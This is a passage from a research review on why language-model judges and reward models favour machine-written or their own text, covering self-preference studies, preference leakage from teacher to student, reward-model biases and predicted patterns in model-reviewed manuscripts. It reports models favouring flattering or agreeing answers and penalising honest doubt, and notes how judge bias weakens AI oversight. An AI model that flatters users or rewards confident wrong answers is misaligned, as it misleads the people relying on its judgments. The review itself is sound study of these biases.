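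| Items | Chose own text | Chose other models' text | Own-model premium, in points | 95% interval | Smallest premium detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | 1.3 | −2.6 to 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | 5.4 | −1.3 to 12.1 | 8.5 |
| All three | – | – | 1.9 | −0.8 to 4.6 | 3.4 |

Żatuchin tested whether the combined premium of 1.9 points could be due to chance by pairing the five authors with the five judges in all 120 possible ways and recalculating the premium each time, as if each judge were the author it was paired with. If it makes no difference who wrote a text, the true pairing should not stand out. The premium was at least as large as the real one in 17 of the 120 pairings (*p* = 0.14). An author's own model was its most favourable judge in 4 of 15 cases, compared with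 3 expected by chance.

The general preference for machine-written text is much larger. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, at rates from 77% to 95%. They chose GPT-3.5's much less often, at rates from 55% to 76%. So the judges share this preference and also tend to agree on which models write best.

Żatuchin treated each cell, rather than each choice, as one observation, because the cells varied about four times as much as they would if the choices were independent. This was partly because some judges were erratic. In three runs of the same test, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. Treating every choice as independent would have led to a different conclusion, since it gives a combined premium nearly four standard errors above zero, almost all of it from the films.

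Position bias could also have hidden a premium. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions much less often than it chose other models', but the order of the texts had decided 72% of the choices involving its own. Among items where it made the same choice in both orders, it favoured its own by 1.9 points. But in the four sets of results where Żatuchin could make this check, removing the choices decided by order barely changed the average premium.

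The test estimates only an average over five models, so one model's self-preference could cancel another's dislike of its own text. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from the same company, and one pair is too few to test for a family effect. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in whether models share one taste, but anyone can recalculate the figures from the public data.

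This result is hard to reconcile with the 6.7-point same-family premium in Awuni and colleagues' panel. An effect that raised a judge's support from 50% to about 57% in an even contest would add roughly 5 or 6 points in these contests, where the rates were between 60% and 80%. Żatuchin's combined test would almost certainly have detected that. The results may differ because short descriptions of a fixed set of facts leave a model less room for its own style than long chatbot answers do.

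Żatuchin also applied the test to a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered questions using one passage from a search and one written by a model. The own-model premium was 14.8 points. But a passage that a model writes about a question contains the answer the model would already give, so the preference may come from that agreement and have little to do with style.

### From teacher to student

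A taste for machine-written prose that all models share has its full effect when a judge compares machine text with human text, but much of it cancels out when the judge compares two machine texts, leaving the preferences particular to that judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared machine texts with each other to test whether a judge favours models trained on its outputs.

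GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions that had only been through pretraining, so that no other teacher's style would interfere. The students then answered test questions, and the teachers judged pairs of students. Let *W*<sub>ij</sub> be the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of teacher *i*, and let *W̄*<sub>i</sub> be the average of the two judges' rates for that student. The leakage score is

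$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

If each student wins 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does, the score is 24%. The score for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini was close to this, at 23.6%. It was 16.4% for students of Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for students of GPT-4o and Llama. Qwen students showed a similar pattern, with scores of 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7% for the same three pairs of teachers.

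If GPT-4o and Llama like the same things, the shared-taste explanation predicts the pairs with near-zero scores, which Li and colleagues treat as exceptions. Two judges with identical tastes would give each student the same marks, so the score would be zero however strong those tastes were. On this reading, Gemini 1.5 Flash was the judge whose tastes differed.

In further tests with Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell as the link between judge and student became more distant:

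| Link between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself a student of the judge, using new prompts | 22.3% |
| The writer was itself a student of the judge, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8% |

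A style can evidently survive two rounds of copying with little loss. Being derived directly from the judge also mattered far more than sharing its brand name. When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's answers with answers from humans or other models, the score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared.

The judges favoured their students' answers without recognising them. When asked to identify those answers, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, no better than guessing. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three groups of students apart with 82.4% accuracy, so the text did carry clear traces of the teacher.

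To find out which traces mattered, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers. For GPT-4o's and Gemini's students, the score in this test fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after changes to style, 9.8% after changes to format and 11.2% after changes to wording. The reductions were smaller for Llama's and Gemini's students. These rewrites can't fully separate the features, because a model that removes a text's format will probably change some of its wording too.

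The score also depended on the training method. It was 23.6% with distillation, where the students copied the teacher's answers, but only 5.2% with synthetic preference data, where they trained on the teacher's choices between other models' answers. This suggests that distillation passes on a judge's taste more effectively, at least in this one pair, though training on preference data may simply have changed the students less.

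Similar patterns appear among models that describe images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 such models write captions for 4,500 pictures and score one another's captions. They adjusted the scores for how each judge used the scale and how well each model's captions scored overall. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, one trained on some of the same data and the other on captions by a LLaVA model. Four models built on Qwen also tended to favour one another.

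GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other's writing, although they come from different companies. A shared taste could explain this if one model learned from the other's outputs or both learned from a common source. But the companies don't disclose their training data, so Koyama and colleagues could not determine the cause.

### Training two judges on the same data

Li and colleagues changed the students and left the judges alone. *Beyond the Surface* describes an experiment that changed the judges themselves. It measures self-preference by comparing each judge with a panel of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, whose combined verdicts it calls gold judgments:

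$$\text{score} = P(\text{judge picks its own answer}) - P(\text{panel picks the judge's answer})$$

In a check on 100 prompts, the panel gave the larger of two Llama models 66% of the wins and human annotators gave it 63%, but the panel and the annotators agreed on only 74% of the individual verdicts.

One weakness of this score is that it counts guessing as bias. The tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B. A judge that guesses picks its own answer half the time, so if the panel preferred its answers 8% of the time, it would score 42 points without any favouritism. The same problem may explain why the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6 points in one comparison and its chat version only 0.2, and it weakens the study's conclusion that self-preference is already present after pretraining.

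The other weakness is that the panel consists of language models, so any taste that all models share affects both terms and cancels out. A low score means that the judge's preferences are close to the panel's, and the panel may be biased too.

The researchers further trained the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the same conversations. Llama's score fell from 10.5 points to 2.1, and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The companies' own chat versions, trained on different data, scored 6.1 and 7.6. Training on the same data thus seems to make models judge more alike. But it probably also made these two write more alike, which would reduce each one's preference for its own answers under almost any explanation of that preference.

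The researchers also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. When the style was "attractive", the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. When it was "humorous", the score for the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 8.4 to 5.9. Style therefore accounts for part of the score. The rest could come from content or, especially for the pretrained model, from guessing.

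### Models that make the same mistakes

Judges may also favour models that resemble them in what they believe. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions, beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

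The observed agreement, *c*<sub>obs</sub>, is the probability that the two models pick the same option. The expected agreement, *c*<sub>exp</sub>, is the probability that two independent models with the same accuracies would do so. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions with four options. Independent models would both be right 49% of the time and pick the same wrong option 3% of the time, so *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.52. If the real models agree on 76% of questions, κ is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5.

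Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on the multiple-choice version, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Overall, judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation came from accuracy, since accurate models tend to agree with accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

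This shows that a judge's bias can extend beyond its own model family, but it is little evidence about a taste for prose style. A judge that has learned a wrong answer will accept it from any model that gives it, however it is written. Goel and colleagues also point out that their result is only a correlation. To test the cause, researchers would have to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable.

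Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. If taste in prose is converging in the same way, replacing a judge with one from another company will remove less and less of the bias. There is some evidence that search systems built on language models share a taste. According to Żatuchin, Wu and colleagues studied the rules by which such systems favour a web page and found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of them.

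### Is this different from low perplexity?

Awuni and colleagues tested one version of the similarity idea by comparing the answers' embeddings, which reflect meaning and general style. They found no significant tendency for judges to give more support to answers that were closer to their own family's (*p* = 0.91). However, two answers to the same question are mostly about the same things, so their embeddings may be close whatever their style. Awuni and colleagues note that the measure does not isolate features such as lists, layout or hedging. Their study also compares judges with one another, so a preference shared by all four families would not show up as a family effect.

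In the same data, how well a judge could predict an answer did help to explain the judge's support for it, so shared taste may not be a separate explanation. If models learn from the same sources, they will predict one another's writing easily. Shared training could then give machine text its low perplexity, and low perplexity could cause judges to overrate it. Or the training may have taught judges to rate certain features highly, with low perplexity only a by-product.

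Perplexity could still explain Żatuchin's result, although a judge should find its own text the most predictable and therefore favour it most. The judges were comparing machine text with human text, and if all five models' descriptions were far more predictable than the human ones, the differences between models might have been too small to matter. Measuring each judge's perplexity on the descriptions could settle this for the three open models, but not for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose probabilities OpenAI has not released.

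Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods slightly supports the perplexity explanation. Training a student model to copy a teacher's answers should make the student's text much more predictable to the teacher, and this produced a large bias. Training the student on the teacher's judgments produced a small bias, even though it passes on the teacher's preferences more directly.

A cleaner test would use human text that models have nearly memorized, such as a much-copied legal notice or a popular encyclopedia entry. Such text has very low perplexity but need not resemble a chatbot's prose. If model judges overrate it compared with equally good but unfamiliar human writing, predictability is enough to create the bias. If they overrate only text in a chatbot's style, they prefer that style for something other than its predictability, and the next question is which part of their training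 rewards it.

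## Does training on human preferences teach models to reward polish?

Preference training is an obvious possible cause, because it trains models on judgments about which answers are better. The retrievers that Xion and Nejdl tested also acquired their general bias towards machine text during later training. According to the polish explanation, people like smooth, well-organised text slightly more than its content deserves, reward models learn this preference from people's choices, and chatbots trained on the rewards apply it when they judge. Such a chatbot would favour polished text by anyone, including a person, without needing to recognise its own text or find it easy to predict.

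### How a surface feature earns a reward

A reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). Developers fit these scores to annotators' choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that an annotator prefers one to the other. Records of these choices usually don't include the annotators' reasons. If annotators choose answers with lists more often, the reward model can fit their choices better by giving such answers higher scores, whether the lists helped or good answers merely happened to contain them.

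Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such patterns in a sample of 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a collection that developers have used to train many reward models. When only one answer was formatted as a list, the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. A reward model that scored answers only on whether they were lists would reproduce this rate by giving lists a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64 points.

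Developers then train the chatbot to score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, π<sub>ref</sub>. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model uses a list half the time and β is 0.1. The bonus of 0.64 multiplies the odds of a list by e^6.4, or about 600. The chatbot would then use lists almost always, even though annotators chose them only about two times in three. Real training may stop well short of this theoretical optimum, but the example shows how training can greatly amplify a mild preference.

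It is less certain that this training also biases how a chatbot judges text. A reward model that gives lists a bonus is already biased in its judgments, but a chatbot has only learned to write what the reward model scores highly. The chatbot uses the same weights to write and to judge, so the preference might carry over, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

### Why annotators might prefer typical text

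Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) draws on work by Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz, Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and others suggesting that people tend to think content is truer and better when it is easy to process. It also cites research suggesting that people examine information less critically when it fits their expectations. Zhang, Yu and colleagues therefore predicted that annotators would favour conventional text, a tendency they called typicality bias.

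Their model of the reward has two main parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

The first part is how useful the answer really is. The second is the answer's log-likelihood under a pretrained base model, used as a proxy for how typical the text is. The weight α sets how much typicality counts, and ε is noise that is the same for every answer to a prompt.

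For example, suppose answer A has a usefulness of 1.0 and an average log-likelihood of −2.5 per token, while answer B has a usefulness of 0.7 and a log-likelihood of −1.5. If α is zero, A leads by 0.3 points and should win 57% of the time. If α is 0.57, A's reward is 1.0 − 1.425 = −0.425 and B's is 0.7 − 0.855 = −0.155. B now leads by 0.27 points and should win 57% of the time, although it is less useful. B ranks higher whenever α is above 0.3.

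*Verbalized Sampling* estimated the α value of 0.57 from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. Using a different base model gave an α of 0.65. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below average to one above.

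Zhang and colleagues also checked how often base models gave a higher probability to the preferred answer in a pair. Across five base models and four datasets, this happened 52% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 labeled one dataset and another had labels from mixed sources, so not all of these preferences were human.

If α is positive, preference training should also make a chatbot's writing more typical, but the size of the effect depends on whether annotators respond to an answer's total log-likelihood or its average per token. The derivation uses the total. Putting that reward into the formula for the ideal chatbot raises the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power would be 6.7, which would concentrate the model's output heavily on its most typical answers. The estimate of α, however, uses the average per token. If annotators respond to the average,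 the power for answers of 200 tokens is only 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 200), or about 1.03. The measured bias therefore doesn't by itself imply that training greatly narrows the model's output.

Collecting more comparisons would not remove people's bias toward conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model can estimate people's preferences perfectly and still preserve this bias. The bias would also make predictable text score well, even if a judge's own perplexity had no direct effect on its scores.

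### Which features do models overvalue?

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite them again without it, so that both versions were model rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models trained on Skywork judged the same pairs, as did GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

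Models chose the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs and vagueness pairs, but on only about 15% of the list pairs. The three chatbots chose the version that flattered or agreed with the user about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The reward models' preference for agreement was close to people's.

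Across all five features, models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, but some of this is ordinary disagreement rather than a bias towards the exaggerated version. A better measure is how much more often reward models chose that version than people did, which averaged 20.5 percentage points. Even this may be too high, because annotators could call a tie and the formula counts a tie as a vote against the exaggerated version. A reward model almost never scores two answers exactly the same, so one with no preference would choose the exaggerated version half the time and could look biased next to people who often called ties.

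Bharadwaj and colleagues then had GPT-4o exaggerate a feature in some of the rejected answers, added these comparisons to the training data and trained the reward models further. The average difference between the models' choices and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 23 points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, but rose by 4 or 5 points for lists and for agreement with the user. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

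This is good evidence that comparisons can change a reward model's preferences, but weaker evidence that the original comparisons created them. In the Skywork sample, answers with jargon beat answers without it only 54.4% of the time, which seems too small an advantage to explain how strongly the reward models favoured jargon. The reward models may have amplified a weak pattern, or the models they were built on may already have favoured jargon.

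Length is the most familiar of these biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer answer matches 57.1% of the human choices in Chatbot Arena. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, most of the 12 judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as other features that reward models can favour.

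Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using a wrong answer, a short right answer and a padded right answer. The short answers averaged 171 words and the padded ones 477. The oldest reward model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, penalised padding so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias can push a chatbot towards other features that the reward model overvalues.

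All five reward models gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to right answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five scored the one stated without doubt higher. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a reward model had answered correctly, it switched to the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model.

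### Do reward models favour their own family?

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu models ranked answers from their own base family slightly higher than other reward models did. It compared how different reward models ranked the same models' answers, which controls for the quality of those answers. Training data also mattered, as reward models trained on Tulu's preference data favoured Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on Skywork data did.

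Fein and colleagues examined style more directly, using 4,800 answers written by 24 models. For each answer, they measured how much more probable it was under one language model than under a panel of nine others, then correlated this with the reward. A positive correlation means that a reward model gives higher scores to text that is typical of that language model in particular. These are the results for three of the ten styles they tested:

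| Reward model | Built on | Qwen2.5 7B style | Llama 3.1 8B style | Qwen3 8B style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| DeBERTa | DeBERTa v3 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 |

All five reward models most favoured the style of Qwen2.5 7B, although none was built on it. Skywork-Qwen 8B and Skywork-Llama 8B had the same preference training but different base models, and the Qwen version favoured the style of its own base model no more than the Llama version did. These results fit better with reward models learning the preference from similar training data than with inheriting it from their base models.

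The correlations are fairly weak, and the largest in the table accounts for about 14% of the variation in the ranking of rewards. Answers typical of Qwen2.5 7B may also simply have been better. Both studies compared models with one another, so neither shows whether reward models favour machine-written text over equally good human text.

### The same judge before and after preference training

The direct way to test the polish explanation is to have a model judge the same texts just before and just after preference training. If the explanation is right, the model should favour polished text more after the training than before, and by a wider margin than human readers do.

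Comparisons between early and later versions of a model are hard to interpret, partly because the early versions may be unable to judge at all. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found that base models of the sizes it tested could not apply a rubric. A difference between the base and chat versions might therefore show only that later training had made the model able to judge. The texts being judged may also differ between versions. *Beyond the Surface* found that chat versions had no stronger self-preference than pretrained ones, but each version was judging its own answers.

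*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The study used OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of small open models with versions available from each stage of training: the base model, the model after learning to imitate example answers, and the model after preference training. Each version wrote very short stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family, so every version within a family judged the same texts.

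To check whether each version could judge at all, the researchers showed it stories beside the same words in random order. Every version chose the real story at least 88% of the time when asked which was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed, but all the later versions failed. One Zephyr version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time.

For the main test, they fitted this equation to each version's choices:

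$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log L_x - \log L_y)$$

Here *p*<sub>x</sub> is the judge's probability of choosing story *x* over story *y*, *L* is length and *s* is the average surprise per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. A negative *b* means that the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held fixed. These are the values of *b* when the judges were asked which story was better, with 95% intervals in brackets:

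| Family | Base model | After imitating examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | −0.057 (−0.12 to −0.01) | −0.048 (−0.11 to 0.01) | −0.064 (−0.16 to 0.03) |
| Zephyr | 0.024 (−0.01 to 0.06) | 0.023 (−0.02 to 0.08) | 0.076 (−0.03 to 0.20) |

The stories in OLMo-2's pairs differed in surprise by 0.40 on average. For a pair with that difference, preference training increased the model's leaning towards the more predictable story from about 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Zephyr moved in the other direction. With only ten prompts, the study could have missed a small change. Compared with the base model, training moved any judge towards predictable stories by at most 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most, according to the study's upper limits.

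The models' writing changed much more than their judging. Measured by the other family's base model, the later versions' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less surprising for Zephyr. Almost all of this change came from imitating examples, before preference training began. Other studies disagree about which stage matters most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which imitation preserved the variety of a model's answers and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the stage that matters most differs between models.

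Between the first and last versions, the effect of length on which story the judges considered better more than doubled in both families. Zephyr came to favour longer stories more strongly, while OLMo-2 unexpectedly came to favour shorter ones.

These results count against the idea that preference training makes judges strongly prefer predictable text, at least in two families of small models. We can infer much less from them about polish, because very short stories are unlikely to contain technical jargon or vague factual claims, the two features on which reward models disagreed with people most often. The pairs also mixed stories from different stages of training, so a judge's preference for stories from a later stage could hide a preference for predictable ones or be mistaken for it. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on factual prose with controlled changes in polish.

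### When do people have good reason to reward polish?

Some of these features help readers. A list can make advice easier to follow, and a longer answer may include something useful that a shorter one leaves out. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, people preferred lists about as much as the reward models did, so the models' 89.5% preference for lists is not clearly a mistake, at least for everyday questions.

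Reward models' preference for jargon is harder to defend. Experts use technical terms, so in ordinary answers jargon may be a sign of expertise, and annotators would be right to favour it slightly. But when a rewrite added only jargon, without any more expertise, people liked the jargon less than they had in the training data, while reward models still favoured it. Penalising doubt is also a mistake when it leads a reward model to choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, even if readers like confidence.

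The objection is stronger for predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to pair stories from the same model that were equally good but differed in predictability. Raising the temperature made the stories less predictable, but it also damaged some of them. One described a river as missing from a map, although the river had not existed for centuries. Choosing ordinary stories that happened to be less predictable led to similar problems. The researchers rated eight pairs blind and preferred the more predictable story in six.

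Annotators may therefore favour typical answers partly because unusual ones are more often incoherent or unclear. Zhang and colleagues matched answers on correctness, but that would not remove differences in coherence or clarity, so their α probably overstates how much people reward typical text for its own sake.

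## What would each explanation predict when models review manuscripts?

Researchers developed the four explanations by studying chatbot answers, summaries, code and other short texts. Each explanation also implies a pattern in the scores that model reviewers would give to manuscripts. In this section, we work out those patterns by reasoning from the explanations, before looking at any reviews. The scores are invented to show the shape of each pattern, not its likely size.

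### A formula for the score

The reservoir abstracts example had three invented models, Alder 1 and Alder 2 from one developer and Birch from another. Suppose Alder 2 is the newer version of Alder 1, and add a fourth model, Cedar, from a third developer. Alder 2, Birch and Cedar each review the same six papers on a ten-point scale, and every paper deserves a 6. Each of the four models wrote one paper, and people wrote the other two, one in polished, conventional academic prose and one in plain, unusual prose.

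The score that reviewer *r* gives to paper *p* is

$$s_{rp} = q_p + \ell_r + m\,M_p + f\,F_{rp} + \lambda\,R_{rp} + w\,X_p$$

Here *q* is the paper's quality and *ℓ* is the reviewer's leniency. *M* is 1 if a model wrote the paper and 0 if a person did. *F* measures how easily this reviewer can predict the wording, *R* is the probability the reviewer assigns to having written the paper itself, and *X* measures how strongly the paper shows the features that preference training rewards, such as polish. The weights *m*, *f*, *λ* and *w* set how many points *M*, *F*, *R* and *X* are worth.

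*M* and *X* depend only on the paper, so they raise its score with every reviewer. *F* and *R* also depend on the reviewer, so they can make a reviewer favour papers it wrote.

*Play Favorites* has the closest published formula, with terms for leniency, self-bias and family bias, but it does not divide the bias by cause. The formula also multiplies quality by a number that measures how closely the judge's scores follow it. In the paper's worked example, that number is 0.8 and the judge adds 0.25 to the score of its own text, so it gives its own text of quality 0.5 a score of 0.65 and an equally good text by another writer 0.40. Because this judge's scores reflect only 0.8 of any difference in quality, the bonus could outweigh a real difference of up to 0.31. The formula for the six papers sets the number at 1 for simplicity.

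### The pattern for each explanation

If only quality and leniency matter, a reviewer gives every paper the same score. Suppose Birch is half a point too generous and Cedar half a point too strict:

| Reviewer | Alder 2's paper | Alder 1's | Birch's | Cedar's | Polished human | Plain human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 2 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Birch | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
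| Cedar | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The remaining tables leave leniency out, so a fair score is always 6.

To illustrate the familiarity explanation, suppose a reviewer adds one point to a paper's score for each unit by which the reviewer's average surprise per token (the logarithm of perplexity) falls below 2.6. Suppose also that this surprise is 1.6 for the reviewer's own paper, 1.8 for a paper by a model from its family, 2.2 for papers by other models, 2.4 for the polished human paper and 2.8 for the plain human paper.

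| Reviewer | Alder 2's paper | Alder 1's | Birch's | Cedar's | Polished human | Plain human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 2 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Birch | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Cedar | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

Familiarity alone would lead a model reviewer to score its own papers highest, followed by papers from models in the same family, other machine-written papers, and human-written papers, with unusual human prose scoring lowest.

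Individual papers would often break this order. *TRAP* (2024) used three models to measure the perplexity of answers from ten models, and the values for a model's own answers overlapped considerably with those for other models' answers. If familiarity is the cause, Alder 2 should score a Birch paper above one of its own whenever it finds the Birch paper more predictable.

Under the recognition explanation, suppose a reviewer would add one point to a paper's score if it were certain it had written the paper. It assigns a 60% probability to having written its own paper and 20% to having written any other paper.

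| Reviewer | Alder 2's paper | Alder 1's | Birch's | Cedar's | Polished human | Plain human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 2 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Birch | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Cedar | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

This is a single step of 0.4 points. It would be a full point with perfect recognition and zero with none. If certainty added only 0.43 points, the amount by which labels changed the average score on a seven-point scale in Chae and colleagues' story test, the step would be 0.17 points.

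Mistakes about authorship could make the pattern harder to see. If Alder 2 mistook Alder 1's writing for its own, the bonus would extend to papers from the same model family. If reviewers thought there was only a 5% chance that they had written the human papers, those papers would score 6.05, and recognition would look like a slight preference for machine text.

The other two explanations predict the same scores whichever model is reviewing. Suppose shared taste adds half a point to any machine-written paper, and preference training adds half a point to any polished one. All four models write polished papers, so either effect alone would add half a point to each of their papers.

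| Explanation | Alder 2's paper | Alder 1's | Birch's | Cedar's | Polished human | Plain human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Rewarded features | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |

They differ only on the polished human paper.

Holding the author fixed and changing the judge removes differences in quality, but when reviewers score one paper at a time, it leaves their leniency in. A second subtraction removes that too. With the reviewer's initial first and the author's second,

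$$D = (s_{AA} - s_{BA}) - (s_{AB} - s_{BB})$$

For Alder 2 and Birch, *D* is 1.2 under familiarity and 0.8 under recognition. It is zero under the other explanations if all reviewers reward the same features equally, but they may not. If Alder's training rewards lists and Birch's rewards flowing paragraphs, each model will probably write in the style its training rewards and give that style high scores. Preference training would then also create a premium for a reviewer's own papers.

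### Changing the paper or the reviewer

The explanations differ more clearly in what should happen when one thing changes:

| Change | Familiarity | Recognition | Shared taste | Rewarded features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model paraphrases the paper | The bonus moves to the paraphraser's family | The bonus moves if reviewers recognise wording, and stays if they recognise ideas | Human papers gain, machine papers stay the same | Only papers that gain or lose the features change |
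| The review form states who wrote it | No change | A paper labelled as the reviewer's own gains, even if the label is false | No change | No change |
| The reviewer is a newer version of the author | A slightly smaller bonus than for its own paper | Little or no bonus | The same bonus as from any model | The same bonus, unless the new version's training rewards other things |
| The reviewer had no preference training | The bonus remains | Probably weaker | Depends on which stage of training created the taste | The bonus disappears or shrinks |
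| A person and a model wrote it together | The bonus grows with the share of familiar wording | Depends on whether the reviewer claims the paper | The bonus probably grows with the machine's share | Only the finished wording matters |

If only quality and leniency matter, these changes should not affect scores unless they change the paper's quality. For example, a paraphrase might make an argument clearer, but then human experts should raise their scores too.

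#### Paraphrase

Suppose Birch paraphrases Alder 2's paper without changing its content. The familiarity explanation predicts that Alder 2's score for the paper will fall from 7.0 towards 6.4, and Birch's will rise from 6.4 towards 7.0. Recognition of wording predicts similar changes, so this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The polished human paper is a better test of the other two explanations. If Birch paraphrases it, the shared-taste explanation predicts that its score will rise from 6.0 to 6.5 with every reviewer. The preference-training explanation predicts that its score will stay at 6.5, because the paper was already polished.

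A reviewer may also favour a paper because it agrees with the paper's argument, and the formula does not account for this. Paraphrasing the paper would not remove that preference. Mahbub and Feng suspected this kind of agreement when judges still favoured their own answers over a competitor's answer that had been rewritten in the judges' style.

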